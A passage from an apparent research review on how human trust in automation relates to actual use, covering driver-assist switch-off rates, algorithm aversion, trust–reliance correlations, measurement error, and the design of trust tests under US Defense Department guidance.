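In 2016, only 51% of cars had their lane systems on. The rise to 87% partly reflects the makeup of the newer sample, about 60% of which was Mazdas and Volvos, the makes with the highest rates. Giving all six manufacturers equal weight lowers the figure to about 77%. The rise is still real, since rates went up at Ford, Honda and Volvo, the three makes in both studies that had room to improve. But the systems had also changed between the studies. Nearly all the newer ones could steer or brake the car back into its lane, and fewer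 of them beeped.

Owners' explanations fit this account. Reagan and colleagues linked their 2016 observations to a survey and found that drivers with lane systems off were more likely to consider the warnings distracting and unnecessary. Changing lanes without signalling triggers a warning, so a driver can hear many warnings that work as designed but aren't useful. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that 54% of warning systems that vibrated were on, compared with 46% of those that made a sound. In a field study that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by 9 to 1.

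Some owners don't know what their cars can do. IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* reports a survey in which used-car buyers were less likely than new-car buyers to know that their car had advanced features and to describe them accurately. Yet Cox and colleagues found lane systems switched on in 89% of cars that had probably changed hands and 87% of those still with a first owner. If the previous owner left a lane system on, it can stay on without the new owner knowing about it. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, works only when the driver engages it, so an owner who doesn't know about it leaves it unused.

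Surveys of drivers usually give higher rates of switching off. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that 42% turned off lane-keep assist, and half of those said it was dangerous, annoying or distracting. Most of those who turned off speed assist felt that they didn't need it. Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* reports that 34% turned off automatic emergency braking, compared with 7% of cars that had it off in the American count. One reason for the difference is that the survey included people who switch features off only some of the time, as GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'* reports, while an observer at a dealership records only whether a feature is on at that moment. The American count also leaves out cars whose automatic braking can't be turned off or comes back on at every start.

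ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* describes a survey in which German truck drivers turned off lane-keeping assist far more often (56%) than adaptive cruise control (15%) or emergency braking (5%). About 32% had received no briefing on how to operate the technology. FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) found that 69% of European drivers used adaptive cruise control frequently or always, and 12.8% actively switched it off. At least 18% therefore neither used it frequently nor reported switching it off. Counting everyone outside the 69% as distrustful would wrongly include drivers who use it less because they mostly make short trips through town.

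### Algorithm aversion

Annoyance explains less when the aid is a forecast on a screen, yet people refuse those too. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined why people often prefer a human forecaster to a statistical algorithm that forecasts better. In five studies, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. The studies therefore measured a decision to delegate, made in advance, rather than a count of overrides.

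Participants who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore err, chose it less often, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They also reported less confidence in it, and people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. This looks like lost trust. The confidence ratings make that reading credible, because the choices alone could also reflect a preference for one's own judgement. That preference can't fully explain the choices, though, since in one of the studies the human forecaster was someone else.

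Three years later, the same researchers found evidence of a wish for control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they let some participants adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts before using them. These participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm over their own forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Permission to move a forecast by 2 points shouldn't satisfy someone who rejects it because they expect it to be 20 points off, so people persuaded by such a small concession probably had some other objection.

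The effects of control and trust are hard to separate here, though, because participants who could adjust the algorithm also became more likely to believe that it was better than they were. They may have accepted the algorithm simply because they had a little control over it, or because that control raised their opinion of it.

An adjustable system also produces more overrides. If an operator agrees to use a temperature program because they can change its settings slightly, they have chosen to rely on it. But a log that counts even slight changes as overrides makes them appear to reject the program every time.

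### When disuse does follow distrust

In some experiments, trust predicts optional use better than the alternatives do. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with an automatic screener that they could use or ignore. She manipulated their trust in the screener, their feelings towards it and their belief in their own ability. Trust and positive feelings both increased use. The wish to reduce mental effort had no significant effect. Neither did belief in their own ability, which conflicts with Lee and Moray's finding that use follows trust minus self-confidence. The difference may arise because the students had never screened luggage and so had little basis for confidence either way.

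Some drivers also switch systems off because they think badly of them. University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* lists mistrust and false alarms among drivers' reasons, and says that some give up on a system after one bad experience. Interia's *To najbardziej wkurza kierowców w nowych autach* reports, in Polish, an Australian insurer's survey of 2,000 people with new cars, in which 60% said they switched assistance features off. Of all respondents, 38% called the systems distracting and 34% said they could make it harder to drive safely. The second complaint is much closer to distrust, because it concerns whether the system helps the driver reach their goal. The British survey's category of "dangerous, annoying or distracting" combines the two complaints, so it doesn't show how many drivers distrusted lane-keep assist.

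Headlines can overstate the link between disuse and distrust. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* reports a warning from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, that misread speed limits may reduce confidence and could lead some drivers to switch speed assistance off. The forecast is plausible, but it doesn't include a count of drivers who have done so.

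When people disable an alarm after repeated false alarms, the classic case of disuse through distrust, their motive can still be uncertain, because false alarms also interrupt work and sleep. The crew of the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, which exploded in 2010, had set the general alarm so that it wouldn't sound automatically. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators that this was to stop false alarms from waking people at 3 a.m. The sensors still reported fire and gas to the control room, so the crew kept the information behind the alarm.

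Operators may also go without an alarm because someone else disabled it. Before a Korean Air jet crashed on Guam in 1997, the US aviation authority had restricted the system there that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low, because the system gave too many nuisance alarms. The controllers on duty would have received no warning however much they trusted it.

Distrust is the better explanation when disuse begins soon after errors that the operator saw and affects only the function that made them. A driver who turns off lane-keeping the day after it steers towards a parked car, but leaves emergency braking on, fits this pattern, while one who has never changed the factory settings does not. Effort is also informative, because a person who goes through several menus to disable a system each time it comes back on must have a reason, although that reason could be the system's noise rather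 than distrust.

Operators may disconnect a pump alarm that is usually wrong because they dislike its siren or because they no longer believe it. An investigator can find out which by replacing the siren with a small light and leaving the detector unchanged. Operators who only minded the siren will leave the light connected and check the pump when it comes on. Those who no longer believe the alarm will ignore the light too, until someone repairs the detector and shows them its record since the repair.

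## How closely behaviour and reported trust agree

Replacing a siren with a light tests one rival explanation in one control room. A more general check is to ask many people how much they trust a system and compare their answers with how they use it. If the two agreed closely, an investigator could infer trust from use without knowing much about the drawbacks of using the system or the operator's workload and self-confidence.

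The classic evidence for close agreement comes from two experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, chose between automatic and manual control of its pump, and rated their trust in the automation. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust and use, with operators preferring manual control when they distrusted the automation.

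A correlation coefficient (r) is 1 when two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 when they show no such relationship and −1 when one falls perfectly as the other rises. Patton lists two coefficients for trust and use from Muir and Moray's work, 0.71 and −0.16, each based on six people. If each coefficient compares only six people, the 95% confidence interval for 0.71 runs from −0.24 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or a nearly perfect one.

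The entry for *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work and marks it as failed. That label has little bearing on the link between trust and use, because the disagreement is over how trust develops. Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended at first on faith in the machine's future behaviour, and only later on how dependable and predictable it was. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) repeated the pasteuriser task twice, once with 12 male students and once with engineering students, and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout.

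### The average correlation

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, its term for reliance in the broad sense. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more.

Patton's dissertation contains an earlier version of the review, with the individual coefficients. She found 14 articles that measured trust by questionnaire and dependence by behaviour, and listed 25 correlations between trust and use, compliance or narrow reliance, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. She gives their average as 0.15 in one place and 0.13 in another, and weighting them by the number of people gives about 0.16. By any of these figures, differences in trust account for only 2 or 3% of the variation in use.

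Suppose a manager picks two operators at random and guesses that the one who uses the system more also trusts it more. Assuming use and trust both follow a bell curve, the guess is right about 55% of the time with a correlation of 0.15, and would be right 75% of the time with a correlation of 0.71.

The average is less reliable than one might expect from 25 coefficients. Experiments by Chien and colleagues supply about half of the weight, and without them the weighted average falls to 0.10. Some participants are also counted several times. For example, the same 98 people are behind four of Huegli and colleagues' coefficients. One article reported its significant correlation with narrow reliance but gave no figure for its non-significant correlation with compliance, which probably makes the average slightly too high.

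The link also differs between settings. Pharmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between trust and compliance among 72 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.62. One of Huegli and colleagues' coefficients for compliance was −0.22, with an interval of −0.40 to −0.02. An investigator can't assume that 0.15 applies to their own plant, or even that the relationship there is positive.

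How often people look at the automation may be a better sign of trust. Patton averaged three correlations between trust and monitoring by eye and got −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the three correlations come from only 41 people, 35 of whom are counted twice. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three further experiments and found a negative correlation for trust based on the automation's performance, but not for trust based on how it works or why its designers built it. Looking is also a poor sign of trust when the job requires it, as it did for the signallers Balfe and colleagues studied.

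### Three questions behind one coefficient

A correlation between trust and use can show whether more trusting people rely more, whether one person relies more when their own trust rises, or whether a change that raises average trust also raises average use. These three results can differ. Suppose three operators rate their trust in an old and a new version of a program from 0 to 100.

| Operator | Trust in old version | Use of old version | Trust in new version | Use of new version |
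|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30% | 90 | 40% |
| B | 60 | 50% | 70 | 60% |
| C | 40 | 70% | 50 | 80% |

Operator A is very good at doing the job by hand and C is not, so A uses the program least despite trusting it most. Across operators, the correlation between trust and use is −1 for either version. Yet each operator's use rises by 10 percentage points when their own trust rises by 10 points, and average use also rises with average trust. Someone who pooled all six pairs of trust and use figures would get a correlation of −0.83 and might conclude that trust discourages use.

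Average trust and average use can also rise together even when no operator's use changes with their own trust. If the new version had raised only A's trust and C's use, each by 20 points, both averages would have risen by about 7 points.

Trust and use had a correlation of 0.68 in Daly's experiment with weapons directors. His warning lowered both, so the correlation mixes that effect with any tendency of more trusting people to accept more recommendations.

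### Whether more trusting people rely more

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators in a flight-like simulation. In each of four trials of about five minutes, the aviators monitored systems, answered communications, tracked a target and managed resources, all at the same time. Automation could take over any of these tasks. It was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

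Ranes and colleagues measured three behaviours separately. Delegation meant switching automation on unprompted, compliance meant switching it on after a prompt that appeared when performance dropped, and reliance was the share of time it stayed on. Before they started, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in the 12-item Checklist for Trust between People and Automation.

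Aviators who were generally more trusting also reported more trust after the trials, but neither measure predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. Delegation depended on the task. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. Compliance depended on workload, which they rated at 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

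With 17 people, a study would detect a true between-person correlation of 0.3 only about one time in five, so finding no link with trust is weak evidence that none exists. The checklist also produced only one score per trial for automation that did four jobs, so it can't explain why an aviator handed over resource management but kept communications in the same five minutes, even if trust in the two functions differed greatly.

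Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, used a much larger sample to test the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a nine-item questionnaire that their institute had developed for the US defence community. Earlier work had compared TOAST scores with what people said they would do, so they looked at real choices. They had 294 people online sort pictures of full cartridges from empty casings, with an optional program called Helper that was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others. Participants first decided whether to use Helper for each case, and later for blocks of four cases, with different penalties for errors.

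On average, participants settled into a steady level of reliance after about 15 trials. That level did not correlate with the TOAST scores they gave at the end. By contrast, a curve based on the penalty accounted for 78.3% of the variation in the average share of people who did a block by hand. This figure describes group averages, which are much easier to predict than individual behaviour.

The questionnaire might explain that result, though small samples can't. Four of TOAST's nine questions are about how well the person understands the system, and five are about how well it performs. A participant who understands that Helper is wrong 40% of the time could score high on the first four and still have good reason to avoid it. Adding all the answers together could therefore hide a link between reliance and the answers about performance. The stakes were also low, since participants could earn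 a bonus of at most one dollar for doing well.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* mentions that Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between trust ratings and behaviour, while two other studies found substantial gaps. In one, Schmitt and colleagues had people answer comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and called the mismatch the "trust reliance paradox". In the other, Wiegmann and colleagues compared people's use of an aid with their estimates of its reliability. On Lee and See's definition, such an estimate is a belief that supports trust, so a gap between it and use doesn't directly show that trust and use diverge.

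### Whether one person's use follows their own trust

Fewer studies address this question, because it requires repeated ratings from the same people. The best evidence is still Lee and Moray's time-series work, in which use followed trust minus self-confidence. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use among the 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. All three are slightly negative (−0.17 to −0.23), though with so few people they are indistinguishable from zero. Even so, the contrast with the time-series result resembles the pattern in operators A, B and C, whose use followed their own trust although the most trusting of them used the program least.

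An investigator with a year of records for one operator may therefore learn more from changes in that operator's behaviour than from comparing operators with each other. But the operator's workload and confidence can also change during the year, and most of the evidence comes from one simulated plant.

The timing of ratings makes it harder to tell whether trust leads to use. Ranes and colleagues collected theirs after each trial, so they compared what an aviator did with an opinion that the trial had just influenced. An aviator who left the automation on for the first four minutes might still report low trust if it failed badly in the last one. To test whether trust came first, a researcher needs a rating from before the behaviour.

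### Whether average trust and average use rise together

Behaviour and reported trust agree most clearly when researchers change how reliable the automation is. In the six studies of this kind in Patton's dissertation, trust and dependence generally rose and fell with reliability. Patton and Wickens add that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. If an engineer improves a sensor and average trust rises by 10 points out of 100, use might rise by only about 5 percentage points. A manager who judged trust by use alone would underestimate how much operators' trust had risen.

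Average reported trust and average reliance could rise together but have separate causes. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), Chancey, Bliss and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. More false alarms reduced compliance, and trust carried part of that effect. More misses affected reliance in the narrow sense, but the evidence suggested that trust did not carry that effect. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examined how the kind of error an aid tends to make influences both trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

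Results are less consistent when workload changes. Of the three usable studies Patton found, one found higher trust and compliance under a heavier load, but more reliance in the narrow sense under a lighter one. In another, a heavier load changed neither trust nor reliance, though people looked at the automated task less. In the third, people also looked less as workload rose, but their trust fell, whereas less looking usually goes with higher trust.

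Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that people's use of an aid could change with its reliability without a detectable change in their reported trust. They analysed data from 80 people who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid went from 50% to 100% reliable for half of the participants and from 100% to 50% for the rest. Participants rated their trust every ten trials. Dependence, measured as the switch fraction, tended to rise in the group whose aid improved and fall in the group whose aid got worse. The difference between these trends was significant, though neither trend was significant by itself. Trust ratings didn't change detectably in either group.

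The ratings may be accurate even though an aid that goes from guessing to perfection ought to gain trust, because the switch fraction can rise without any change in attitude. Suppose a person's first answer is right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, they switch in 30% of the cases where they were right and 50% of the cases where they were wrong, because they tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. With an aid that is right 50% of the time, they were right in 70% of the disagreements, so they switch in 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36% of them. An aid that is always right disagrees only when they are wrong, so they switch in 50% of the disagreements. They therefore follow the better aid more often without having noticed that it is better.

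Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. If so, they also had little way to judge the aid, and a flat trust rating may have accurately reflected what they thought.

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite pattern, in which trust ratings followed the car's accuracy. Forty-two students watched videos of an automated car. In each session, half of them first saw ten videos in which the car coped with every hazard, and the other half saw ten in which it failed. Everyone then watched 20 more, in which the car was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate depending on the session. The video paused before each outcome, and the students said whether they would take over. Afterwards they could change their answer, and they rated their trust.

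The ratings soon matched the car's accuracy in both groups, but the takeover answers still reflected the first ten videos. Students who had started with successes had a higher agreement fraction, and those who had started with failures changed their answers less often. One explanation is the reluctance to switch that Gao and Lee modeled.

The agreement fraction is a doubtful measure of trust here, though. It counts how often a student's answer matched whether the car went on to fail. A student who never wanted to take over would score 95%, 80% or 70%, because the car succeeded that often. A student who foresaw every failure would score 100%, and some foresight was possible because fog or snow accompanied the failures. The students were also answering questions about a video, with no risk to themselves.

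In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac and colleagues (2025) argue that the questionnaire did not fully capture drivers' trust. They analysed video of 25 drivers in eight near-collisions in a driving simulator. The simulated car behaved identically for everyone, but they told one group that it was partially automated (Level 2 on the industry's scale) and the other that it would handle all aspects of the drive unless it asked them to take over (Level 3). They coded hand position from 1 (hands resting off the wheel) to 5 (a hand at the top) and treated higher positions as a sign of lower trust.

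| | Level 2 group | Level 3 group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position, 1 to 5 | 3.60 | 2.45 | Significant |
| Trust on the Checklist | 3.56 | 3.70 | Not significant |
| Trust on Chancey and colleagues' scale | 6.88 | 8.53 | Not significant |

Petkac and colleagues conclude that the Level 2 drivers trusted the car less and that the questionnaires failed to detect this. But the experimenters had told only the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel and their feet over the brake. Following that instruction would explain the gap in hand position even if both groups trusted the car equally, just as a requirement to use a system would explain why people use it.

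Comparing individual drivers also gave little support for hand position as a measure of trust. Hand position did not correlate significantly with any part of either questionnaire, except that Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher (r = −0.65). Higher hands were supposed to indicate less trust, so this correlation is in the opposite direction, and one such result among many tests could be chance.

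### How measurement error weakens a correlation

Low correlations may also reflect noisy measurement. If a questionnaire and a behavioural count both contain random error, the correlation between them will be lower than the correlation between the things they measure. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

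A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people, which is separate from how often the machine is right. If the true correlation between trust and use is 0.50, and the reliability is 0.80 for the questionnaire and 0.60 for the behavioural count, the observed correlation will be 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.35. A researcher who squared it would report that trust explains 12% of the variation in use, when the true figure is 25%.

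Behavioural counts can be very noisy when people make few decisions. Suppose operators' true acceptance rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The reliability of the observed rates is then only about 0.40 with 10 decisions per operator, rising to about 0.87 with 100. Some of the low correlations between behaviour and reported trust in the literature may therefore come from sessions with few decisions.

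But noise alone could explain an average correlation of 0.15 only if there were a great deal of it. If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of about 0.22. Petkac and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.94 for the Checklist. If that figure is right, a true correlation of 0.50 would shrink to 0.15 only if the behavioural measure had a reliability of about 0.10, with nine-tenths of its variation being noise.

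The 0.94 is probably too high. It is a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a person's answers to different questions agree at one sitting. It doesn't show whether they would give the same answers an hour later, or whether the questions are about trust. Someone who ticks "agree" for every statement in a list of similar ones will raise alpha without revealing whether they trust the automation.

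### The case against the questionnaire

Defenders of behavioural measures have good grounds for saying that the ratings could equally be at fault when reported trust and behaviour disagree, though investigators often blame the behaviour. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that two common trust questionnaires are only weakly related to each other, so a weak correlation between one of them and behaviour is no surprise. They also found that the trust and distrust items in the Checklist measure separate factors, though researchers often add them into one score. An operator who admired a program's accuracy but was still wary of it would then get a middling score.

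Timing is another weakness, since Petkac and colleagues' drivers answered from memory after the last of eight near-collisions. Ayoub and colleagues object that the Checklist measures trust in general and can't track how it changes between situations, so they used six questions after each video. A driver may trust a car on an empty motorway but not at a junction in fog, and one overall rating can't match the driver's behaviour in both. Existing questionnaires may also be poorly suited to some newer systems. This concern motivates *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025), which deals with autonomous agents that work as members of human teams.

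These faults are probably not the main reason a rating fails to predict behaviour, because ratings mostly respond well when a system becomes more or less trustworthy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about the use of generative AI, describes tests by McGrath and colleagues of the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both responded when the researchers changed how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it, though people may not act on that intention.

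The ratings in Ayoub and colleagues' study followed the car's accuracy, and Daly's participants reported less trust after his warning. Patton and Wickens found that ratings changed more than behaviour did. These results make it unlikely that ratings are mostly noise, but they don't prove that the questionnaires measure trust, since a person can give a 95% system a higher score than a 70% system just by remembering how often each one failed.

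Behaviour responded to many things besides trust. Ranes and colleagues' aviators delegated according to the job and complied according to their workload. If delegation and compliance were both good measures of one attitude, they should have had more in common. Porter and Fealing's participants responded to penalties, and Petkac and colleagues' drivers were told where to put their hands. The data therefore suggest that reported trust and behaviour disagree mainly because behaviour has other causes, and that faulty questionnaires and short sessions make the disagreement look larger than it is.

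Some researchers have changed their methods for this reason. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats reliance as practical to measure, but *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) warns that without care one "may just measure reliance", and uses self-reported trust instead. An investigator who has only a log could, with little effort, check whether it matches operators' reported trust by asking ten of them a few questions about one function shortly before they use it.

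## Designing a test that can separate trust from use

An investigator who can run a test, rather than only study a log, can control some of the causes of operators' behaviour other than trust, measure the rest, and see whether use still follows trust. Suppose a company wants to know whether its operators trust the program that recommends settings for the production line, and it can spare some operators and a training simulator for a few days.

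### The procedure

The operators first need a real alternative to the program. If they can't set the line by hand in the time they have, they will accept its recommendations whether or not they trust it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of missile defence, where an incoming munition may leave the operator too little time to respond effectively. A short trial without the program shows whether the operators can do the work by hand, and how well. It also shows whether the program is so much better than the operators that accepting every recommendation is the only sensible policy.

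How much a tester can observe depends on the operator's role. When a person must approve or reject each recommendation, the tester can observe a choice for each one. When a person only monitors the system and steps in if necessary, the tester mostly observes inaction. When the system runs without human oversight, the only choice left is whether to deploy it.

Participants also have to believe that they are allowed to refuse the automation. The tester can tell them so, keep individual results from their supervisors, and ask them what they think would happen if they refused. People are also slow to switch modes, so a simulator that starts every session in automatic will record more use than one that starts in manual. If the tester assigns the starting mode at random, the difference in use between the two starting modes shows how strong this reluctance to switch is.

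Participants' choice of whether to use the program must affect something they could lose, since people need trust only when they have something to lose. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* mentions an experiment on planning convoy routes in which the danger was a simulated attack. Participants lose nothing themselves when a simulated convoy is hit, so a bonus for good results makes the risk more real. The bonus for a given result must be the same whether or not they used the program, because paying them extra to use it would act like a mandate.

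Next, the tester keeps the number of batches per hour, the time it takes to start the program and the size of the bonus constant, or records them if they have to vary. Workload can still differ when the number of batches is constant, because a program that errs more often gives operators more to correct. The tester should therefore ask every group how hard they are working.

Participants should complete a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust before the first session. Then, before they choose whether to use the program on a batch, the tester asks how likely the program is to get the batch right, how likely they are to get it right without the program, and how much they trust the program. The third question is necessary because expected accuracy is only one part of trust. Answering these questions can change behaviour, since a person who has just given the program a high trust rating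 may feel obliged to use it. To check for this effect, the tester can ask the questions before a random quarter of the batches and compare use on those batches with use on the rest.

The tester should randomly assign participants to one of two versions of the system that differ in reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on attempts to match trust to a system's abilities. They excluded experiments that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because judging whether a rise in trust is appropriate requires knowing how good the system is. Both versions should produce false alarms and misses in the same proportion, because the two kinds of error affect behaviour differently. Participants also need practice with their version before the first rating, since they can't respond to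 errors they haven't seen.

For every output, the log should contain the operator's initial judgement if there was one, the output, any check, the decision and the correct answer. Someone has to establish the correct answer for accepted outputs as well as rejected ones. The log should also record the software version. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), a manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test plans to state when and how often developers train the models, and whether they do so during the test. If a program learns from Monday's corrections and errs less on Tuesday, operators may override it less, and a tester who doesn't know the program changed may mistake this for growing trust.

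At the first natural pause after an override, the tester asks the operator for the reason. The question should be open, because a list that begins with "I didn't trust it" makes operators more likely to give that answer. The tester should ask the same question after a random sample of acceptances. If only overrides lead to questions, accepting becomes the easier option and the override rate falls. The reasons for accepting are also informative, since an operator may have had no time to look. People can misjudge their own motives, but the tester can check their answers against the log. An operator who says they accepted outputs because of time pressure should accept fewer when the line is slow.

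Finally, the tester repeats the sessions over several days, because early behaviour depends heavily on what people thought of automation before they arrived. For some participants, the automation's reliability should fall partway through and then recover. If their trust ratings recover but their use doesn't, the cause may be reluctance to switch back, or confidence they gained while working by hand.

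A simulator test can't establish how people behave at work. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed. Students were reported as participants in 29 of the 61 laboratory studies, and experts in only eight. The company should therefore test its own operators and repeat a smaller version of the test on the real line.

### The US Defense Department's guidance

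The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a 2024 framework for testing how people use AI-enabled systems. It says that testers can hardly establish causes from behaviour alone, and recommends combining behavioural measures with surveys and interviews. It also says that reliance is hard to evaluate in a test that requires people to use the system.

That admission probably applies to many tests, since testers usually tell the crew to use the new system. A tester in this position could reserve a few missions in which the crew may choose whether to use it. If that is impossible, the tester can record how often the crew checks the system's outputs, and should report the rate of use as a condition of the test, not as a finding about the crew.

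Yet the framework defines calibrated trust by behaviour, as reliance that matches the system's performance. This definition has practical appeal, because a commander cares more about what soldiers do with a system than about how they answer a questionnaire. But a crew ordered to use a system it distrusts will rely on it all the time, and if the system is right 98% of the time, the crew's trust will look almost perfectly calibrated.

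Matching reliance to a system's performance can also be bad policy. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, its operator working alone is right 60% of the time, and the operator can't tell which cases either will get wrong. Following the system in 70% of cases gives 67% accuracy (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 60), while always following it gives 70%. If the operator is right 90% of the time, following the system in 70% of cases gives 76%, and never following it gives 90%. The right level of reliance depends on the operator's ability as well as the system's.

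CDAO may be using "matches" more loosely, to mean that people should rely more on a system where it performs better. But it would be clearer to compare reported trust with the system's performance, and to judge reliance separately by whether people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) keeps the definition. Its summary of the CDAO framework lists behavioural tests, surveys and interviews as the available measurements but leaves out both warnings, so a tester who read only the summary might not realise that required use is a problem. The guidebook recommends measuring trust across operational conditions and then evaluating its calibration against the system's performance. This recommendation is better than the definition because testers can follow it without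 treating reliance as trust.

Other parts of the February guidebook support a more careful design. Testers should measure workload in both normal and abnormal conditions, and should assess training on representative soldiers rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews. For human-machine teams, the Department of Defense adds that good outcomes are insufficient evidence, and testers must find out whether the decisions behind them had valid reasons. Most of that discussion is about the machine's decisions, but the point applies equally to an operator who accepts a correct output because a supervisor is watching. According to the glossary, automation bias, a tendency to over- or underestimate how dependable automation is, can also confound tests of human-AI teams.

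The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook, the source of the missile defence example, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which the department says testers can measure more objectively. However, the guidebook covers autonomous systems that act physically and excludes decision aids, so it doesn't apply to programs like the company's. The department also cautions that measures of teamwork between people and machines assume people respond predictably, which they may not do under stress, and that validating measures of trust requires significant investment.

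The September guidebook also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A contractor who must show that crews accept 90% of a system's outputs could reach that figure by making the reject button harder to find. Testers should therefore avoid setting a target for reliance, and the manual for operational tests doesn't set one. It requires testers to evaluate whether users have confidence in the system, can predict what it will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and notice and react to unexpected behaviour. A crew that uses a system constantly but can't predict it would do poorly in such an evaluation.

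### Combining different kinds of evidence

Triangulation, which means studying one question with several methods, helps because behaviour, ratings and interviews have different faults. For example, a mandate raises use but need not raise ratings, and a badly worded question distorts ratings without affecting use.

Suppose that operators who distrust a program are three times as likely as those who trust it to override a given correct output, and four times as likely to give the program a low rating. If an operator is initially equally likely to trust or distrust the program, an override of a correct output raises the odds of distrust to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. If the operator also gives the program a low rating, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%.

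Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that errors in the two signs are independent, which they may not be. An operator who overrode an output because they were in a hurry might later give the program a low rating to justify the override, and the rating would then add little evidence. Collecting the rating before the choice removes this problem. Surveys and interviews can also be wrong for the same reason, since a soldier who wants to please the interviewer will probably have given favourable answers on the survey.

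The US Army has tried such a combination. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes work to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. The team collected qualitative and quantitative measures from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, simulations, engineering events and force-on-force exercises, which are mock battles between two groups of soldiers. Using several settings helps because each puts different pressures on soldiers, and someone who praises a system in a table-top exercise may switch it off when an opponent is approaching.

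### Delegation and checking with money at stake

Testers can also make behaviour more informative about trust by letting people choose whether to delegate a whole task. Wischnewski and colleagues argue that people need less trust in a cooperative task, where a system advises and the person decides, because they keep more control. Delegating the whole task exposes them to more of the system's errors, so the decision to delegate should depend more on trust.

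In the simplest paid version, participants answer every case themselves, so delegating saves no effort. Before seeing the system's answer, they choose whether the system's answer or their own will count, and they earn $2 if the chosen answer is right. A participant who wants only to maximise their earnings will therefore delegate when they think the system is more likely to be right than they are. Dietvorst and colleagues offered a similar choice by letting people tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts.

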